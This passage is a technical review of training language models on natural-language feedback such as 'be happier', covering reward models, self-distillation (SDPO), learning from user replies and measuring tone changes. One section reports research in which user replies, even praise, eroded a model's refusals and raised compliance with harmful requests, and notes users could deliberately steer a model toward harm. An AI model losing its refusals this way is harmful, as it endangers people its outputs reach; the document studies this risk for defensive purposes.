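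Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting how confident the training labels could be. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it usually became almost certain which answer was better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% certainty corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. Bai and colleagues restricted these probabilities to 40–60%, which reduces the largest possible reward difference to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. Without this limit, the models learned to give more extreme responses. A trainer could use the same restriction to keep a slight preference for a happier answer from becoming a very large reward.

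A reward can also favour a detail that nobody requested. OpenAI's models used goblin metaphors because of a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, whose description specified playful language but didn't mention creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

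Removing the reward didn't immediately solve the problem. OpenAI found many examples of the creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. A trainer who finds a similar habit in a model trained to be happier would need to check any later training data that contains that model's answers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of a reward for positive sentiment. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model wrote natural-sounding text with very negative sentiment. This suggests that one sentiment scorer could train both a happier and a sadder model, as long as its scale runs from sad to happy. If the scorer measures only cheerfulness, reversing the sign might just produce flat answers.

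A scorer can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by preferring a happier story only because it mentions a wedding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by giving scorers extra reward for writing critiques similar to human ones, but only when they also make the correct choice. From about 70 training steps onward, these scorers outperformed those trained only on whether their choices were correct. For "be happier", human critiques could teach the scorer which kinds of cheerfulness readers like, but it might still learn to write convincing critiques without basing its scores on them.

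## Self-distillation from corrections and user replies

A reward model can identify which words in an answer a comment counts against. The model that wrote the answer can provide similar information, because its probabilities change when the comment is added to its prompt. If "Unfortunately" becomes much less likely when the reply "be happier" is added, the reply probably counts against that word.

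*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* turns this into a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works much like context distillation, except that the text in the prompt is a response to one particular answer instead of a fixed instruction. SDPO doesn't require rewritten answers, labelled phrases or a separate scorer.

### Rescoring the model's own answer

The model answers a prompt $x$ with $y$, then receives some text $f$ in response, such as a program's error message, a critique or a user's reply. With $f$ added to its prompt, the same model computes the probability of each possible token at each position in $y$. This is much faster than generating a new answer. The model with $f$ in its prompt is the self-teacher, and the model without it is the student.

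Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{stopgrad}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

on answers that the student has just written. "Stopgrad" means that the gradient calculation treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, as in prompt pursuit. Without this step, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore $f$.

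The gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning, but every token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In an invented example, a traveller asks how to spend a three-hour delay, gets an answer containing "Unfortunately" and "enjoy", and replies "be happier". At its position in the answer, "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.25 without the reply in the prompt and 0.05 with it, so its advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.25) = -1.61$. The probability of "enjoy" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so its advantage is $\ln(0.4/0.1) = +1.39$. A word whose probability stays the same has an advantage of zero. The update makes "Unfortunately" less likely and "enjoy" more likely the next time someone asks the same question, even if that person never asked for cheerfulness.

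As in context distillation, the push against "Unfortunately" would weaken as the student approached a fixed target of 0.05. But the self-teacher's weights usually change along with the student's, so the target can move.

An update based only on the words the model wrote doesn't specifically raise the probability of a better word it didn't write. Making "Unfortunately" less likely frees probability for every alternative, whether cheerful or not. Comparing the model's full distribution with the self-teacher's also raises "Luckily" directly, if the self-teacher prefers it. The two updates have the same gradient on average because the model sometimes writes "Luckily" by chance. In the paper's programming experiments, comparing the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked better than comparing one.

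SDPO also avoids the reversal that can affect feedback-conditioned training, because it relies on how an instruction-tuned model already responds to "be happier". But a model that uses feedback badly is also a bad teacher, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Programming and the comparison with revised answers

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The self-teacher's prompt contained error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own correct solutions if it had found one.

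The researchers also had the self-teacher write new answers and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones, a method close to ILF. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers. The average score on four other tests fell from 43.5 to 41.4 with fine-tuning, slightly more than with SDPO (to 42.4) or GRPO (to 41.8). The creative-writing score fell from 13.7 to 8.9 with fine-tuning and to 11.1 with SDPO, which is a reason to check prose quality after any of these methods. The comparison doesn't include the weighted training on revisions in Song and colleagues' RL from Text Feedback, which might have done better than plain fine-tuning.

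Rescoring can also help when the model can't yet write a good revision. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of nine very hard problems, using feedback from its failed attempts. The self-teacher's initial accuracy was below 1% on nearly all of these problems and a further 19 hard ones, so training on revised answers would have provided almost no correct examples at first. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO solved the very hard problems in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

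### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied SDPO to ordinary conversations. They split each conversation into triples of the history, the model's answer and the user's next message. The self-teacher's prompt contains the history, the next message and a note that this message is a future user message and should guide the answer. No one has to mark the message as feedback or decide whether it is positive.

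In the main style experiment, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user, with these preferences described in its prompt. After each summary, Qwen3-8B wrote a brief reply about the style, and the researchers trained the summarizer on that reply. Qwen3-8B then compared the trained model's summaries of 256 new posts with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders.

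The trained model won over 85% of these comparisons after 50 interactions (about three updates, at 16 interactions per update) and over 95% after 200 (about twelve updates). It also did as well as the original model prompted with a full description of the user's preferences, and sometimes better, although the trained model was never given that description.

When the experiment was repeated with other combinations of concise or detailed, casual or professional, and beginner or expert, the model adapted quickly to all of them. The same procedure moved the same model in opposite directions depending on what the replies asked for, which is close to the control needed to train on feedback such as "be happier".

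It is less clear how well these results apply to people, since models played every user and judge in the style experiments. The simulated user had instructions to comment only on its stated preferences, whereas a real user might complain about a mistake, ask something else or leave. In the summary experiments, the user and the judge were also the same model, Qwen3-8B, with the same description, so the summarizer may have learned what Qwen3-8B rates as casual. The judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness, so an inaccurate summary could still win. A win rate of 95% measures how often the judge preferred the new style, but not how large the difference was.

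### Reversing a preference and adding new ones

In another test, the simulated user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon lost the first style and learned the second. It would probably adapt in a similar way if a user asked for happier answers for a month and then for sadder ones.

The test measured only the preferred style, so it doesn't show whether the model's other behaviour also went back to how it was. Two opposite rounds of training could restore the original tone and still leave the model less accurate. Checking this would require comparing the twice-trained model with the original and with a model trained only on the second preference.

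Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained one Qwen3-8B model on three preferences in a row, for 500 interactions each. One simulated user disliked emojis, another disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the third wanted short, direct answers without much formatting. The prompts were varied requests from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and served as the judge, because the smaller Qwen models were too unreliable. The model kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones.

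All three preferences ask the model to leave something out, and one answer can easily satisfy them all. "Be happier" and "be more concise" might also be compatible, but filler praise is one of the easiest ways to sound happier. Asking for cheerful answers without flattery would therefore test the method harder than this experiment did.

A second research group has since reported similar results for plain self-distillation. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on replies from simulated users with writing-style preferences. Over 50 to 250 interactions, the trained models beat the originals in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons on average. They won only 57.3% to 69.7% of comparisons in a test of whether they could use personal details that users had mentioned in earlier conversations.

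Hwang and colleagues argue that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. In their method, the model writes down its guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as more replies arrive. Both the student and the self-teacher then see these guesses in their prompts. A fuller version, which also keeps summaries of past conversations, raised the win rates on writing style to between 88.2% and 92.1%. For a user who types "be happier", the written guesses may be more valuable than the few extra points of win rate. The user could read "prefers cheerful answers about everyday problems" and correct it before the model wrote a cheerful condolence letter. But part of the personalization then stays in the prompt rather than in the weights.

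### Real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on 14,000 real conversations, with about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat conversations, chosen because users showed dissatisfaction, corrected the model or asked for a revision. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the trained models were rescoring other models' text.

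The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval and IFEval test how well a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. ArenaHard has one set of prompts on mathematics and programming and another on creative writing.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and code | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
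| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, training improved the models without making other abilities worse. This is almost true, but Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on mathematics and programming, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points there when trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the filtered conversations. Many of the gains are small, though Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval.

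When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged answers and ignored the replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those answers doesn't explain these gains. SDPO can learn from a bad answer because it lowers the probability of words that the model would be less likely to write after seeing the reply, whereas fine-tuning makes every word in the answer more likely.

None of these tests measured tone, and none of the trained models adapted to a single user. The experiment shows that replies from many people contain a usable signal on average, but not how a model would change if thousands of real users asked for happier answers and others asked for sadder ones.

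### Replies that have nothing to do with the answer

Many messages in a real conversation aren't feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the advantages for several example exchanges. In one, the model drafted a work email and the user replied, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." Informal words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received large negative advantages. In another, the model wrote a short email and the user asked for 27 × 4. The advantages were close to zero throughout, so the update would have barely changed the model.

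This filtering happens without a judge, but the researchers sometimes saw weakly positive advantages after a change of subject, especially on words the model had been unsure about. A user who gives up on a gloomy answer and asks about something else could therefore make such answers slightly more likely. Small errors could add up over millions of conversations. The examples were also selected, and all came from one model.

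A relevant reply can still be meant for only one answer. Someone who asks for a formal rewrite may want formality in this email and not in the next one. SDPO trains the model as if it should have followed the request from the start. Unlike C3PO, it has no step that limits the feedback's scope, and Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test for overgeneralization. If many users share one set of weights, training on one user's reply can also change the answers others get.

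### Why a theoretical argument for the method fails for commands

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that SDPO increases the user's satisfaction. One of its assumptions is that adding a reply $o$ to the prompt works like Bayesian updating on the evidence that the user sent it. The advantage of a whole answer is then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

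which measures how much more likely the reply is after this answer than after the model's answers in general.

Taken literally, this gives the wrong result for "be happier". In the earlier example, where 30% of the model's answers are sad, the reply has a probability of 0.9 after a sad answer and 0.34 overall. The sad answer's advantage would be $\ln(0.9/0.34) = +0.97$, so training would make sad answers more common.

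SDPO works on commands because an instruction-tuned model treats them as requests rather than evidence. The note telling the model to let the message guide its answer encourages this, so the note's wording probably matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their assumptions as idealized, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

### Predicting the gain before training

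Since the self-teacher is just the original model with more text in its prompt, a trainer can measure how well it performs before training. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) tested whether this measurement predicts how much the student will improve. They gave Qwen3-8B's self-teacher six kinds of extra context for programming problems, such as general advice, error messages or another attempt's correct solution. For each kind, they measured the gap in accuracy between the self-teacher and the student, then trained the student for 50 steps.

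The improvement was close to a linear function of the initial gap:

$$\text{improvement} \approx 1.49 \times \text{gap} - 0.003$$

The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.949, and it predicts an improvement of about 14.6 percentage points for a gap of 10 points. The student can gain more than the initial gap because the self-teacher also improves during training. With one kind of context and four sizes of Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the slope was almost the same (1.51) and $R^2$ was 0.977.

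For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope was only 0.66, so the same gap predicts an improvement of 7 points. The fit was even closer, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but the reported p-value of 0.043 implies that it used only three data points. A trainer would need a few complete runs to find the slope for a new model. The experiments also covered only programming.

Before self-distillation for tone, as before context distillation, it is still worth checking how much the prompt changes the answers. If "be happier" in the prompt barely changes how happy they are, the model has little to learn from self-distillation.

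The trainer should measure the change in happiness as well as the change in probabilities, because a self-teacher can differ from the student in many ways unrelated to the goal. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of context for mathematics problems. Complete solutions changed the model's probabilities the most at all three model sizes, but gave the best results only at the smallest.

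### What to put in the self-teacher's prompt

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied how closely feedback should follow the model's own answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. In one condition, the self-teacher's prompt contained a correct reference solution. In another, it contained a critique from a larger model, QwQ-32B. To write the critique, QwQ-32B copied the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrote the attempt from the first incorrect step onward.

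| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Self-distillation with a reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Self-distillation with a step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

The test set had only 30 problems, with 12 attempts at each, and the researchers reported each method's best checkpoint for each measure. So the difference of about five points between the two kinds of self-distillation could be partly luck.

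The token advantages may explain the difference. The reference solution was worded differently from the student's and sometimes took another approach, so the self-teacher gave negative advantages to almost every token, even when the student's solution was entirely correct. With the step-by-step critique, the self-teacher gave positive advantages to correct steps and strongly negative ones around the error.

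Whether the critique repeated the student's text affected the advantages. When the critique only said that a step was correct, without repeating it, the student's correct tokens got negative advantages. When it repeated a wrong step before correcting it, the wrong tokens got positive advantages. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to repeat sequences already in their context.

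Complete rewrites could cause the same problem with tone. If the self-teacher's prompt contained a cheerful version of an answer that was reworded throughout, training would discourage harmless words along with the gloomy ones. A critique that kept the useful advice verbatim and changed only the last sentence should concentrate the update on that sentence. "Be happier" alone is less specific than such a critique, but it doesn't supply competing phrases.

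The programming experiments in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gave broadly similar results. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the self-teacher's prompt contained just error messages and test results, 42.6% when it contained just a correct solution the model had written, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to both lowered accuracy to 44.5%. It also made the student's answers less varied, because the self-teacher tended to stay close to the attempt.

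Tian and colleagues found that very short hints can be enough. They compared complete solutions, averaging 657 tokens, with three kinds of hints averaging 18 to 39 tokens. One named a method, another described how to view the problem, and the third gave only the problem type. In the main runs, the best hint beat the complete solution by 1.4 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.6 points for one with 8 billion. For a model with 1.7 billion, the complete solution was slightly better. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, two of the hints still helped the larger models on average, but by less than a point on the main measure.

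These gains are small, and no kind of hint was best on every task, but they suggest that a capable model can learn from a general instruction without a full example. That gives some reason to think a two-word command such as "be happier" could also work.

### Forgetting and collapse

A self-teacher that changes too quickly can destabilize training. When the self-teacher in the programming experiments always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the self-teacher's weights gave 48.8%, and updating them slowly toward the student's gave 49.3% to 50.6%. Kleine Buening and colleagues define their self-teacher with the student's current weights and report no such collapse, but their style experiments were short.

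Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a frozen self-teacher for each stage, SDPO learned the first task faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with 44.7%. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, not far above the 32.7% it scored before training, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. The model collapsed after the third task when the self-teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update. GRPO learned more slowly but ended above the original model in every category.

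The sequence of four tasks was very different from the one in which a model kept three preferences, so the two results may not conflict. The preferences were compatible and applied to the same kinds of prompts, and each took only 500 interactions to learn, whereas the four tasks required different kinds of answers. Teaching a model to be happier, then more concise, then better at spreadsheets would fall somewhere between these two cases.

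Wang and colleagues also found that tasks very similar to the training data usually improved and very different ones were mostly unharmed. The largest losses were on tasks in between, which were similar enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. If tone works the same way, training on cheerful everyday letters might harm a model's condolence letters more than its sorting functions.

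Part of the remedy is to update the self-teacher at intervals and freeze it in between. In math-only training, replacing the continuous 5% updates with a partial refresh every ten steps raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. A complete refresh at each interval raised it to 72.9%.

*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of failure in small models. Gradients became erratic, and around the same time the answers suddenly became much shorter. The paper's method uses a form of ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and self-distillation only on incorrect ones. It also limits the size of each token's update, with a smaller limit where the model is already confident. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 67.0% accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems,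 compared with 60.7% for standard self-distillation. Like MulFeRL, the method depends on a checker that can separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### When replies weaken a model's refusals

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards harm through repeated replies. SDPO doesn't distinguish between someone who complains about every refusal and praises every evasion and someone who wants shorter summaries, because both provide the same kind of training signal.

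Later work found that this kind of training can make a model less safe even when users have no bad intentions. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, adapted the setup with simulated users and trained Qwen3-14B on 20 harmful requests, which the model initially refused or answered safely. The simulated users accepted its refusals and often praised them, for instance by appreciating a "clear and firm response". Even so, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with on a separate test rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the model trained on answers from the self-teacher instead of its own, the share reached 64%.

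Feedback of a single word could have a stronger effect, with "Excellent" on every answer raising compliance to 97% when training used the self-teacher's answers. The irrelevant remark "I like Owls" raised it to 73% when training used the student's own answers. These figures come from the checkpoints with the highest combined scores on two tests of harmful behaviour, so they are close to the worst point in each run. Scores on mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, so a trainer who checked only those would have missed the change.

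Measuring the self-teacher before training would also have missed the harmful tendency. Putting "Excellent" or "I like Owls" in the original model's prompt didn't make it comply more often. The tendency appeared only as the model learned repeatedly from its own altered predictions. So a satisfied user who replies "Excellent" to a cheerful answer may still be changing the model, including more than its tone.

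Training for tone would mostly use harmless prompts, which lowers the risk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no such effect with randomly generated harmless prompts. But when they searched for harmless prompts that pushed the model toward compliance, training on the student's own answers to those prompts alone raised compliance from 31% to 53%. Anyone training a model on user replies should therefore test its refusals regularly, whatever the replies are about.

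Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to govern how it interprets user feedback, but they didn't test this. There is some evidence that it could help. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used "Do not help with my request" as the feedback, compliance stayed about the same or fell. That instruction would make the assistant useless if it applied to every request, so the principle would have to keep the model refusing harmful requests while still letting "be happier" change its other responses.

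## How the approaches compare on direction, size and side effects

Published scores for these methods aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures. The table lists how each method uses the feedback and what its main experiments found.

| Method | Text that goes in | What the loss matches | Text at test time? | Direction and size | Scope and side effects | Evidence concerns |
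|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers (ILF) | A comment on each answer | The chosen revision | No | Summaries beat human ones 31.3% of the time (27.3% after training on first drafts); code rose from 26% to 36% | Moved further from the original model than training on human summaries did | Content, correct code |
| Prompt Baking | A standing prompt | The prompted model's token probabilities | No | Negative sentiment rose to about the prompted level | Unknown for the sad prompt | **Tone**, instructions, facts |
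| Preference pairs (C3PO) | One sentence and its topic | Which answer is the revision, plus original answers elsewhere | No | Adherence 0.56 (0.68 with prompting) | Change out of scope 0.15 (0.50 with prompting) | **Style**, content rules |
| Labelled answers (ALT) | A label on each answer | The answer, given its label | Yes | Toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.082 | Fluency held only with a divergence penalty | **Tone**, summaries |
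| Feedback-conditional policy | A comment on each answer | The answer, given its comment | Yes | Accuracy 68.5% or 17.1%, depending on the comment | The negative comment also brought longer answers and more code | Correct mathematics |
| Descriptions | Many paraphrases of a chatbot's habit | The description itself | Only the chatbot's name | Correct habit rose from 2% to 17% | A few contrary examples can undo such training | **Style**, choices |
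| Command kept in the training prompt | A request for the trait | The supplied answer, given the request | No | The requested trait mostly failed to carry over | Other traits in the answers did carry over | **Tone and style** |
| Phrase scores (Text2Grad) | A critique of each answer | No target; scores weight each word | No | Summaries 0.291 (0.262 with PPO) | Reasoning scores rose slightly | Content, correct code |
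| Self-distillation (SDPO) | The user's next message | The model's own probabilities after it reads the message | No | The new style won over 95% of comparisons | Small changes in mathematics and code in a separate run | **Style**, correct code |

Results on code and mathematics are weak evidence that a model will follow an arbitrary instruction such as "be sadder". A model can become more accurate through practice alone, without using the content of the comments, but it would not become sadder that way. The feedback-conditional policy is a partial exception, since the same weights gave far fewer correct answers when the prompt contained a negative comment.

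Of the results on tone and style, the Prompt Baking experiment is the closest to the "be happier" or "be sadder" example, though it covered sadness but not happiness.

### A test with twin models

A trainer could test obedience directly by training three copies of one model, one with "be happier", one with "be sadder" and one with an irrelevant command such as "use metric units". The method, training prompts and number of updates should be the same for all three. Each copy then answers neutral prompts not used in training, such as a question about storing onions. The original model answers the same prompts, first without a command and then with each mood command in its prompt. Judges not used in training score every answer from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy) without being told which model wrote it.

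Here is how the results might look, with invented scores.

| Command | Original model | Command in the prompt | After training, no command | Prompted shift | Trained shift | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be happier" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.20 | +0.14 | 70% |
| "Be sadder" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.40 | −0.28 | 70% |

The share recovered is the trained shift divided by the prompted one:

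$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{original}}{\text{prompted} - \text{original}}$$

Training on "be sadder" shifted the score twice as much as training on "be happier". Prompting with "be sadder" also had a larger effect, and training recovered the same share of the prompting effect for both commands. A reader of the answers would notice the absolute shift, but the share is more useful for comparing training methods. The share is unreliable when prompting has little effect. If prompting moved the score from 0.60 to only 0.62 and training moved it from 0.60 to 0.64, training would appear to recover 200% of the prompting effect.

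The copy trained on the irrelevant command shows how much the score drifts because of the training procedure. If that copy scores 0.63, the drift is 0.03. If the other copies drifted by the same amount, "be happier" contributed 0.11 and "be sadder" contributed 0.31, or 55% and about 78% of the prompted shifts. The gap between the happier and sadder copies is 0.42, or 70% of the prompted gap of 0.60, and any drift they share doesn't affect it. If the happier copy had scored 0.74 and the sadder copy 0.70, the happier result alone would look like a success, but the command would account for very little of it.

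The trainer should also test every copy for overgeneralization, using unrelated prompts, such as a request for a sorting function, and prompts where the mood would be out of place, such as a condolence letter. The trainer should include questions with known answers to check whether the copies have become less accurate.

ALT and the feedback-conditional policy need a slightly different test because their models still receive a comment at test time. The trainer can give one trained model opposite comments, then test it with no comment to see whether its default tone has changed.

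### How well models follow a tone in the prompt

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat for broad requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it writes. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how well the answers expressed each requested sentiment, from 0 to 4. For broad requests such as high enthusiasm, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 1.40 without help and 2.67 to 3.12 with an instruction in the prompt. Three worked examples raised this to between 2.93 and 3.21. Prompting also did better than steering overall, especially when the request was for a specific word such as "hooray".

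Models don't necessarily follow requests for opposite moods equally well. Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, told 12 open-weight models to play characters in various moods, from very negative to very positive and from very calm to very excited. The models' text was generally more positive and less excited than requested. In longer conversations between two models, requests for a negative mood often produced text more than two points too positive on a five-level scale.

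The moods also faded. When Fazzi and colleagues paired a very happy character with a very unhappy one, their moods initially differed by about 2 points. After 20 rounds, the difference was 0.2 to 0.4 points for three of the four models, but still 1.4 for Mistral. In one exchange, the happy character's jokes soon had the unhappy one laughing. A twin test that used only single answers would not detect this fading.

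Models that are cheerful by default also have less room to improve. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) reports optimism scores of 81 and 83 out of 100 for a Llama and a Qwen model before any intervention. Editing their weights raised these scores to 97 and 99, gains of about 16 points, while the same method raised humour from almost zero to 79 and 88. Because the models were already optimistic, the smaller gains don't show that optimism is harder to teach.

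Even a successful mood prompt can make answers less useful. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80 questions in each of six emotions. With the best prompts, 97.5% of its answers to the factual questions were still correct. In some of the failures, the model expressed the emotion by saying it didn't know the answer. For example, it wrote that it was sad because it didn't know the formula for table salt.

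Sahler and Jentzsch also fine-tuned the model on 96 examples. It then scored 0.743 out of 1 for expressing the requested emotion, about the same as with a simple prompt (0.739), but correctness fell to 90.4% and the answers became repetitive. Because the training set was tiny and the model is old, this result is a better reason to run the prompted baseline than to reject fine-tuning.

With more data, training can do better than prompting. *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to match a requested valence (how pleasant the text is) and arousal (how excited it is), each given from −1 to 1. The average distance from the target was 0.138 with a prompt, 0.122 with four examples in the prompt and 0.092 after DPO training. Fine-tuning on human-written sentences gave 0.131, hardly better than the prompt. The target stayed in the prompt at test time, so the experiment shows that the model followed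 requests more closely, not that its mood changed lastingly.

### Right direction, wrong distance

Many evaluations of tone report how strongly the requested and measured moods correlate. This correlation can be high even when the model responds very weakly to the request. For example, if a model answers requests for −1, 0 and 1 with text that measures −0.26, 0 and 0.26, the correlation is perfect, but the mood changed only about a quarter as much as requested.

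Kim and Khalid (2026) report a close result in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B with a similar DPO method. They measured the gain, which is the slope of measured mood against requested mood. A gain of 1 means the text moves as far as requested. For valence, the correlation was 0.94 and the gain was 0.26. When they requested the most pleasant tone possible, the answers' valence averaged only about 0.19. The gain for arousal was 0.13.

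The answers available for training seem to be the cause. Kim and Khalid built preference pairs from answers sampled from the original model, and the most extreme valence among the samples for each prompt was on average only 0.22 from neutral. DPO can't favour a very happy answer if the model never writes one. Requesting extreme moods more often and sampling more varied answers raised the gain for valence to 0.40, and to 0.44 with Qwen3-8B. Kim and Khalid made these changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

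In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, preference pairs made the model overshoot instead. This is probably because their pairs always favour more headings, whereas Kim and Khalid's favour the answer closer to a stated target, so an answer that goes too far can lose. Turning "be happier" into pairs in which the happier answer always wins is closer to Geng and colleagues' method, because the command has no target.

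Kim and Khalid also show why a twin test needs several training runs. Over three runs of the improved method, the standard deviation of the gain was 0.02 for valence and 0.07 for arousal. The average gain for arousal was only 0.14, so a single run could show twice that gain or almost none.

### Changes nobody requested

Chang and colleagues' steerability measures can put a number on side effects. Suppose a user wants to change one attribute $h$ and leave another, $s$, as it is. With a subscript 0 for the starting value, a star for the target and a hat for the result, the two errors are

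$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|h^* - \hat h|}{|h^* - h_0|}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{|\hat s - s_0|}{\sqrt{(\hat h - h_0)^2 + (\hat s - s_0)^2}}$$

Miscalibration is the share of the requested change that is missing or excessive. Orthogonality is the share of the actual movement that was in directions that weren't requested. In the invented test, taking the prompted score of 0.80 as the target, the happy twin's miscalibration is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3. If its answers also became more effusive, from 0.40 to 0.50 on a similar scale, its orthogonality is 0.10/0.172, or about 0.58. The happiness score alone would not show this side effect.

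Chang and colleagues asked models to change three of four attributes of a text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality, at 0.718. When asked only to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its median total error was 0.535 on requests that separated the two attributes, such as harder but less formal, compared with 0.404 on requests to move both together. Larger models were better at changing an attribute by the requested amount but hardly better at leaving others alone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the attributes was emotional.

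Training reduced the total error, but rewarding only the requested attribute increased side effects. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.1-8B to change reading difficulty or formality. With a reward for the requested attribute alone, miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.542, but orthogonality, which is higher when other attributes change more, rose from 0.147 to 0.366. With a reward that covered both attributes, miscalibration was 0.294 and orthogonality was 0.160. The untrained model had low orthogonality partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged. A reward based only on happiness also covers a single attribute, so other attributes would probably drift.

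Excitement is likely to change along with happiness. When *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used activation steering to make text more pleasant, arousal, or how excited the text sounds, rose by 0.49. Steering toward less pleasant text also raised it, by 0.22. People generally rate both strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more exciting than neutral language. The happy twin might therefore gush, and the sad twin might sound agitated when the user wanted something quieter.

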